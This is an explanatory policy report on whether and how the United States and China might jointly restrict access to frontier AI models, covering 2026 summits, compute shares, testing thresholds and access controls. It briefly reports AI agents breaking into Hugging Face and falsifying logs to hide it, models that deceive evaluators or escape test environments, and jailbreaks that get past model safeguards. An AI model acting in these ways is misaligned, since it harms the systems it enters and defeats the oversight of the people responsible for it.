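# A US-China agreement to restrict access to frontier AI: how it would work and how plausible it is

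## What a joint US-China restriction on frontier AI would be

A joint US-China restriction on frontier AI would be an agreement between the two countries to keep the most capable general-purpose AI models from criminals, terrorists, foreign companies and perhaps other states. Which models count as frontier changes from year to year. The two governments have announced no such agreement. Their talks in 2026 dealt with other matters, such as human control over major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported such control as an outcome of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow worked together to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* cites that history as a parallel for cooperation on frontier AI safety.

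### How outsiders get access

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training produces. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning specialized chips and processing time on them. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer.

Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a hosted model, which means they send requests over the internet to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can refuse customers, and serving only approved users is called managed access. Hosted access is the easiest kind to deny. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) point out in *The AI Divide*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that nobody can stockpile it, because every request depends on live infrastructure that a handful of firms run and that a government can order them to close.

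Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies afterwards. A restriction could therefore stop only future open-weight releases.

A state or company can also train its own model, using chips it buys or rents. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project of the research institute Epoch AI. Renting also lets Chinese firms remotely use the best American chips, which they cannot legally import, in Southeast Asian data centers. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes this as one of the harder loopholes to close.

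Know-how also spreads through published papers and researchers who change employers. Developers with hosted access to a model can partially copy it through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), the US government accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and the Chinese government calls the accusation unfounded. Winter-Levy and Leicht also point to theft through cyberattacks.

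### Denial, pacing and warning

Public debate tends to run joint restriction together with two other kinds of agreement that the same two governments might sign.

A pacing agreement would limit what the United States and China themselves develop. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. It proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people keep the applications they already have. A joint restriction is close to the reverse, because the two countries could build as fast as they liked provided they kept the results to themselves. A pacing agreement also raises a dispute over which country comes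 first, a question that a joint restriction would leave open. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and he proposes trade pressure as the remedy.

Under an incident-warning agreement, each side would tell the other about serious AI accidents, or help to establish where an AI-enabled cyberattack came from, so that neither mistakes an accident for an act of war. The agreement would not restrict anyone. The US proposed such a notification mechanism before the September 2026 summit, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. An opinion article in the same newspaper, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, rates incident warning as the most feasible form of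 cooperation.

Policy proposals often mix these. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants both an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and a definition of the threats that would oblige both countries to slow down. Others deliberately leave access out. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) favors a modest exchange of technical practices. It would exclude from discussion export controls, open-source policy and access to US models, all of which a joint restriction would have to regulate.

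If the United States and China slowed down while other countries did not, those countries could catch up, and frustrated researchers could move there to help them. A serious pacing agreement would therefore probably need some denial to last, though denial does not need pacing.

### Narrow and broad denial

The narrow version would exclude only non-state actors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns in *AI risks from non-state actors* that, for several hundred dollars, anyone can use models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and program better than all but the best humans. The Indian Express article observes that both governments would like AI that finds software vulnerabilities for their own use. Neither government gains if criminals have it. Chan leaves open whether coordination between two countries would be enough.

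The broad version would also exclude other states, possibly including allies. The common interest of the US and China in this version is much less clear, because the excluded states would include France, India and the United Kingdom. Winter-Levy and Leicht call these countries "AI middle powers" because they have money and capable governments but cannot build frontier systems alone.

In practice, the narrow version could have much of the effect of the broad version, even if its text mentions only terrorism. A company that hosts a model can screen each customer, but one that publishes a model's weights cannot keep terrorists from getting them. To keep an open-weight frontier model from criminals, the two governments would have to stop its release altogether, which would also deny it to universities, businesses and ministries in every other country.

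The two countries could also reach the same result without a written agreement, if each decided on its own to restrict access. Some of this has already happened. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that the US administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The article also includes a White House official's statement that the government does not approve private releases. The US government briefly limited foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. The US official Jacob Helberg said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe, in The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026). China is moving toward a rule that would keep its most capable models closed and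 available only to approved users, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle for AI Model Supremacy*.

The motives matter here. Tech Policy Press traces the American controls at least partly to a suspicion that Chinese users would turn American models against US infrastructure, and finds the mirror image of that fear in Beijing. So the two countries are restricting access largely because of each other, and third countries lose out along the way. Such a situation is also less stable than a deal. Either government can reopen access whenever it likes and pick up the customers whom the other has turned away, and only an agreement would give it a reason to hold back. (The Carnegie Endowment (2026) uses similar words for something else: its "AI safety in parallel" means that the two countries share information about threats and safeguards, each to strengthen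 its own.)

### What the two countries hold

A joint restriction is conceivable because the United States and China have so much of what frontier AI requires. In February 2026, Winter-Levy and Leicht wrote that the two countries together have 70 percent of leading machine learning researchers and 90 percent of the world's compute, and invest more than twice as much in AI as all other states combined.

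Their essay gives no source for the 90 percent figure. It most likely comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters and found 75 percent of their total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Winter-Levy used the same American figure a few months later in a paper with two colleagues, which makes the link more likely but doesn't prove it. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though its compilers think the distribution is broadly representative. It also records where the clusters are located, which is only weak evidence of who uses them. The blog post *AI Empires Are Rising*, apparently drawing on Oxford research, also gives the two countries a 90 percent share, but of the number of advanced AI data centers, regardless of size.

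Newer estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and domestic production data to estimate in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts compute by owner rather than location. It assigns over 70 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and just over 5 percent to all Chinese companies together. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), another *Foreign Affairs* essay, estimates that American firms have roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms roughly 10 percent.

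| Source | What it counts | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Location of large clusters, from a sample | Early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Ownership of leading AI chips | End of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Under 25%, including other US firms |
| *The Myth of the AI Race* | Control by each country's firms | January 2026 | About 70% | About 10% | About 20% |
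| Epoch AI, chip imports | Destination of compute since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

The last column matters most for a joint restriction. If the two countries hold 82 percent of compute rather than 90 percent, outsiders have almost twice as much. That remainder is scattered, though. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put the European Union's share below 5 percent and estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. American companies also own some of the chips in other countries. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so both countries' position in compute depends partly on factories that neither government runs.

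Developers are just as concentrated. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. He also notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. For 2025, BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a secondhand summary of the Stanford report, gives fifty American models, thirty Chinese and five South Korean. An August 2026 chart by Poleg shows that the two countries account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

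The two countries' joint dominance in private AI investment is mostly American. Shimabukuro (2026), again citing Stanford's figures, reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, about 23 times the Chinese total, which would put China at around $12 billion. That figure understates what China spends because it leaves out state funding.

The term "AI duopoly" usually refers to these shares, just as two firms can dominate a market without speaking to each other. Related terms are used in the same way. Segal calls the AI world "bipolar", and *The Myth of the AI Race* expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". In *The Two Empires of AI*, the British politician Tom Tugendhat and Christopher Ahlberg call the United States and China empires because only they have the talent, energy and capital to build such systems without anyone's permission. None of them describes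 a pact to shut others out. Winter-Levy and Leicht come closer to this idea when they warn that middle powers depend on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing. But they mean separate decisions by the two governments, and one of the strategies they discuss is to play the two suppliers against each other, which a joint restriction would make impossible.

### The gap between the two

The American lead in compute is large, but its size depends on the method of counting. The figures in the table imply a ratio of anywhere from five to one to well over ten to one. Smuggling explains part of the spread. Epoch AI's ownership figures omit smuggled chips, but it separately estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would add almost four percentage points to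 China's share of the world total, which the Stanford report puts at 17.1 million. Neither count includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*. The unit of measurement also matters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent by electrical power, probably because the chips available there do less work per watt.

Chinese chip production is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips.

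The two countries are much closer in models. The best American model had a 2.7 percent lead in March 2026, according to BestHub's summary of the Stanford report. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, almost matched its leading American rivals. In January, *The Myth of the AI Race* already described the difference as marginal for everyday work such as translation or routine code.

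The gap may not be so small. Rankings of released models can miss the strongest American ones, since Anthropic, for example, at first gave Mythos to only a handful of partners. How Chinese developers achieved their results is also disputed. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand; the Chinese government has pushed back, and the company has not responded. If that accusation and those of distillation are correct, part of China's progress depends on American chips and models, and China would fall further behind without them. If they are wrong, Chinese developers have come close to the frontier with a small fraction of the compute, and other countries might hope to do the same.

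## What the two governments have agreed so far

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to restrict anyone's access to AI models. Both governments published some of the announcements in almost the same words. Others carry much less weight because they rest on what one American official told a television interviewer.

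### Nuclear weapons and trade, 2024 and 2025

The two governments held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, then-President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. This was a declaration of principle that did not define human control or provide for inspections, and it covered only how each country would run its own arsenal. It is still the clearest common position the two have taken on a particular use of AI.

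Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the resulting deal covers tariffs, soybeans, rare earths and the chemicals used to make fentanyl, but not AI. The provisions closest to AI concern chips. The United States suspended for one year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to affiliates of companies already subject to them, and China promised to end its investigations of American firms in the semiconductor supply chain.

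Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected Trump and Xi to meet as many as four times in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). Three meetings had taken place by late November, and AI came up around each.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On the second day, Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers" would start talking and would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026). This is the closest that officials' statements around these summits came to a joint restriction, and the protocol would match the narrow version. The immediate cause was probably Anthropic's Mythos. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the model had exposed major software vulnerabilities, and officials feared criminal or terrorist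 groups would use it to disrupt the financial system.

Bessent also said he thought such talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". He doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. According to Reuters, he added that Washington would apply "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world". Under a protocol on those terms, China would adopt an American standard, and Bessent did not say what it would get in return.

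Bessent spoke only of something the two countries were going to do, though some websites have since described the protocol as a signed pact. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published two days after the visit, lists results including an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, new boards for trade and investment, and the return of some American poultry to the Chinese market, but it does not mention AI. This omission is weak evidence by itself, because each government chooses what to publicize. Fox News (2026) reported, for example, that the White House left Taiwan out of its summary of the leaders' talks, while in the Chinese summary Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship. But an agreement to keep powerful AI from terrorists would have been a bigger success than some of the results listed, and it is hard to see why the White House would have left it out.

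After the Beijing visit, one government had announced a plan, and later commentary also suggests that there was no finished agreement. Ten days later, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, wrote that the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", which describes a setting for talks. In July, Asia Times was still reporting on plans for the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency.

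Asia Times also reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Bessent gave the opposite explanation, so each side's public heard that the other had agreed to talk out of weakness. Most of the 28 partners are in the Global South, and a broad joint restriction would shut them out.

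### New York and Washington, September 2026

The notification proposal came on September 20, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans wanted each country to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described this as a channel for communication, well short of a treaty. Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

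At this stage only the United States had made a proposal. The Associated Press headline *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) credits both countries, but the article attributes the proposal to Washington alone. Li confirmed that the two sides had discussed AI and called the talks "not bad". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned AI-related issues but did not respond to the American proposal.

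Trump did not seem to want much from the summit on AI. He wrote beforehand that it would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China's position was the same. Xi's public remarks at the White House were more cautious. He said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

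After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The substance is nearly identical. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the incident channel is a separate item.

The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November". The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

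The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments therefore did not use the same word for the technology in their first common announcement. This probably matters little for a dialogue, but a restriction would need an exact, shared definition of the systems it covers.

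The September texts also cover less than Bessent did in May, as their AI items do not mention non-state actors, access to models or a protocol. These texts are the only AI commitments that both governments published in 2026, so the aim closest to a joint restriction dropped out when the two sides had to agree on wording. The public record does not show which side dropped it, or whether the Americans ever proposed it to the Chinese in writing.

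### What the incident channel still lacks

The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek trade press article.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* interviewed specialists about how the channel might be used. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expects that one trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. In one recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of Brookings would concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an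 accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach the leaders quickly.

A government can't warn another about an accident it hasn't heard of, so Triolo argues that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the information on, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He also doubts that the channel would last unless it protected sensitive information.

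A working channel would not restrict anyone's access to models, but it might help a later restriction, because officials who had already exchanged warnings about accidents would have somebody to call when they suspected a breach. Notification is useful to both sides when a problem is accidental, but a government that had secretly broken an agreement would have no reason to report itself.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

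Bessent described the next steps in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on November 10. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries were setting up the direct channel and he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly, and his remarks are consistent with the September texts. Pre-release testing was a new item on the public agenda. It is also the item most relevant to restricting access, because a government would need a way to identify dangerous models before it could restrict them.

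Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Three days earlier Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI vary more than they did in September.

The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC after returning to Washington that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he restated this as a rule that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Only the first version would prohibit a drone from selecting and attacking a single vehicle without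 human involvement, because that is a military decision but not a major operation. The United States is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. In September its secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

The Chinese account is much more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's version and Xinhua's, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". That could include weapons but does not single them out. The evidence for the military understanding is therefore an American account and a Chinese statement compatible with it. Udinmwen pointed out on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

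The other claim is that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported this on the day of the meeting, but BigGo is a secondary source, and the phrase does not appear in either government's reported statements. The Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

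Trump gave the report some support the next day, when he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details about what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though his own condition was that these not destroy trillions of dollars in value. The guardrails are therefore best read as something Trump says the two leaders intend to negotiate.

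On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He could still accept an agreement with China, since rules between two countries are not global. A joint restriction would be harder to reconcile with Xi's position. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi had called for shared international rules and technical standards, in keeping with China's offer of AI partnerships to poorer countries. It would be awkward for him to then agree to shut those countries out.

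The incident channel seems to have made little progress by then. Both governments had agreed in September to establish it, but in November The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. The newspaper may have worded this loosely, or the governments may have found less common ground once they discussed details. VOA had expected the next round of the dialogue around the time of the Shenzhen summit, but press accounts of the summit describe the leaders' own conversation about AI and mention no separate session.

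Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. As of late November, that meeting had not yet taken place. The trade truce was due to run until January 10, 2027, so tariffs would again be on the agenda alongside AI.

### Who conducts the talks

The September announcements do not name an agency to lead the dialogue on either side. In practice, economic officials have handled AI. Bessent and Greer did so for the United States in New York, where they met the Chinese vice premier and the trade negotiator with whom they were also discussing tariffs. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions or new regulators could do the technical work.

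This arrangement has the advantage that the same people can trade a concession on AI for one on soybeans or rare earths. But Bessent, the American official who talks to China about AI, does not control the export licenses that China cares about most. When CNBC asked him in May about reports that Chinese companies had received approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, he said he knew nothing about it and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. Trump's advisers also disagree about those licenses. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish.

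Bessent's view of Chinese AI would also complicate a negotiation. In November he called Chinese models dangerous and, according to Frudd's report, claimed that any AI-based attack comes from them. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, because the agents that carried it out were built with OpenAI models. But a negotiator who believes the claim will see a joint restriction mainly as a way to make China withdraw its models, with few duties for American companies.

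### How far this is from a joint restriction

| Subject | Date | Announced by | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons use | November 2024 | Both | Statement of principle |
| Protocol to keep models from non-state actors | May 2026 | US Treasury secretary | Stated intention, absent from the September texts |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September 2026 | Both | Agreed, no lead agency named |
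| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Both | Agreed, no start date or triggers |
| Exchange of testing practices | November 2026 | US Treasury secretary | Expectation |
| Humans in military decisions | November 2026 | US officials | Compatible with the Chinese account, which is more general |
| "Joint guardrails" | November 2026 | Trump | To be negotiated |

None of these entries is backed by a signed text on AI. A joint restriction would need at least a list of the models it covers or a test for identifying them, a duty on each government to deny outsiders access to them, a way for each to check that the other complies, and a penalty if it doesn't. The two governments have agreed to none of these.

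The two governments have come closest to agreement on a common test for dangerous models. If American and Chinese officials compared their methods for testing models, they might eventually judge the same models dangerous, which could lead to a common test. The only support so far for a duty to deny access is Bessent's remark in May. For checking compliance, the incident channel would give each government only what the other chose to report, not a right to inspect. The only penalties so far are those the two countries threaten against each other over chips, and Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks.

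Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the two governments can agree to, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group was more hopeful, thinking a notification mechanism could set a precedent for other countries. Events so far support McGuire's view. Two months after the summit, neither government had publicly settled which incidents it would report, a far easier question than which customers to turn away.

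## How access to models would be restricted

Between June and December 2026, each government built, for its own purposes, part of the system that a joint restriction would need. The full system involves six steps. A government sets a capability threshold, and testers measure each new model against it before release. The developer of a model above the threshold keeps its weights closed and secured. Somebody then approves users, the developer monitors what they do, and the same rule applies to foreign customers. The United States has done most on testing and on choosing who may use a hosted model. China has concentrated on weights, in a draft rule that would require a license to export them. A joint restriction would need to control both hosted access and weights, because an outsider who cannot get a model one way will try the other.

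### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is based on the compute used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Developers can calculate this number before training begins. Several rules use 10^26 FLOP, including a California law and an American export rule of January 2025 that the Trump administration dropped that May. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that South Korea's implementing decree and a Chinese safety framework use roughly the same figure.

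As a common standard, the 10^26 FLOP threshold would currently miss every model that Chinese developers have released. Their largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Under a joint rule based on compute alone, American developers would have to close their best models while Chinese developers could go on publishing theirs.

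China's own draft rule, published by its commerce ministry on October 16, has two further tests, and a model that meets any of the three is covered. One is whether the model has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed that mark by October. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stop just short of the limit. The other test is whether the model ranks in the global top ten, which is harder to evade but also harder to apply. ChinaTalk points out that the draft does not name a ranking body, that rankings often disagree, and that a high place on any one measure, such as usage or training efficiency, might be enough.

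The United States uses a test of what a model can do. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The benchmark measures danger more directly than compute does, so a dangerous model doesn't escape coverage just because it is small. But because the benchmark is classified, developers can't tell in advance whether their models will be covered, and other governments can't adopt the same test.

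Publishing the threshold and keeping the test secret would help. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), by an AI policy consultant, notes that export rules have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption key lengths or processor performance and classified methods of assessment. This arrangement would be enough for American companies, but Chinese officials would probably also want to see the test, to check that both countries meant the same thing by a score. The NSA would be reluctant to show them which attacks it considers difficult.

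A fixed parameter threshold also becomes outdated. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If other developers follow, a threshold of two trillion will soon cover ordinary models, and the two governments would have to keep renegotiating it. A top-ten rule adjusts automatically, but it stops restricting a model once ten others have overtaken it, even if the model is just as dangerous as before.

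### Testing before release

Under the American order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and have kept it confidential. Neither they nor the companies have to publish results or disclose whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model.

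The framework's coverage is also uncertain. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to top-tier products from American developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. In mid-October it was still unclear whether the framework would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments, one of the gaps Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions*.

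A second voluntary American commitment covers AI companies' own controls. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House in September. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could supply some of the information a restriction would need. But the published milestones concern keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, and do not mention who may use the models.

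China already has a compulsory review system, under which a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China may have to complete a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. Regulators can also inspect the company's training data and algorithms. Beijing set up this system mainly to control what AI tells Chinese users, and testing for dangerous abilities is a newer concern. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that a national standards committee now lists models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments among the risks, but only in unenforceable guidance. The binding rules also apply only to public services in China, so they may not cover a developer that just publishes its model's weights.

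A matched rule would therefore need compulsory testing in the United States and binding tests of dangerous abilities in China. Each side would also need to be able to trust the other's testers. A model's score depends on how long the testers let it run, which tools they give it and how hard they try to get around its safeguards, so two honest agencies could reach different results. An agency may also have its own uses for what it finds. Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy of the American framework partly because early access gives the government a head start on offensive cyber capabilities.

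### Keeping the weights

A restriction on a model above the threshold lasts only as long as nobody outside the approved group has a copy of the weights. The developer decides which employees can access the weights and which data centers store them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so many of those data centers belong to other companies.

The files can fit on a single portable drive. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. One dishonest employee or one successful break-in could therefore undo the restriction as completely as publishing the model would. The developer might not notice, and then neither government would know that the restriction had failed. Pre-release testing adds some risk if it gives more people access to the model, so the American order requires cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for any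 access the government receives.

The export rule that the Trump administration dropped in 2025 covered model weights. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have discussed penalties for leaking or stealing advanced models. Neither the American order nor the parts of the Chinese draft that analysts have described sets a security standard for storing weights. Two governments that wanted to rely on each other would need such a standard, because a capability is only as secure as its least protected copy.

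### Approving and watching users

At first, developers chose the users themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program called Daybreak. Under the June order, the government and the developer select the first trusted partners together. This is meant to give defenders a head start. Officials are also supposed to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate. De Mooy found that nobody had published the criteria for choosing partners.

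Whoever approves a customer needs to know who the customer is, who owns it and who will use the model. The last is the hardest to establish. According to Tech Policy Press, Chinese researchers widely use American models through overseas proxies, although the developers do not officially serve China. To the developer, these users appear to be customers in the proxy's country.

Once a customer is approved, only the developer can see how they use the model. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to find and shut down jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Its staff and outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of searching, but the company still expects someone to find one, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

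Monitoring catches some people. In September Anthropic reported that it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Nobody can say how many attempts it missed. Monitoring is even harder in cybersecurity, because a programmer who wants to repair a piece of software and a criminal who wants to attack it may both ask a model to find the flaws in its code. This ambiguity was central to the only case in which the US government has cut off foreign users.

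### The Fable and Mythos curbs

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

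The US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger was real. A US company had told senior officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and use its full cyber abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. An unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An agreed test might have settled the dispute, but the benchmark Trump had ordered was not due until August.

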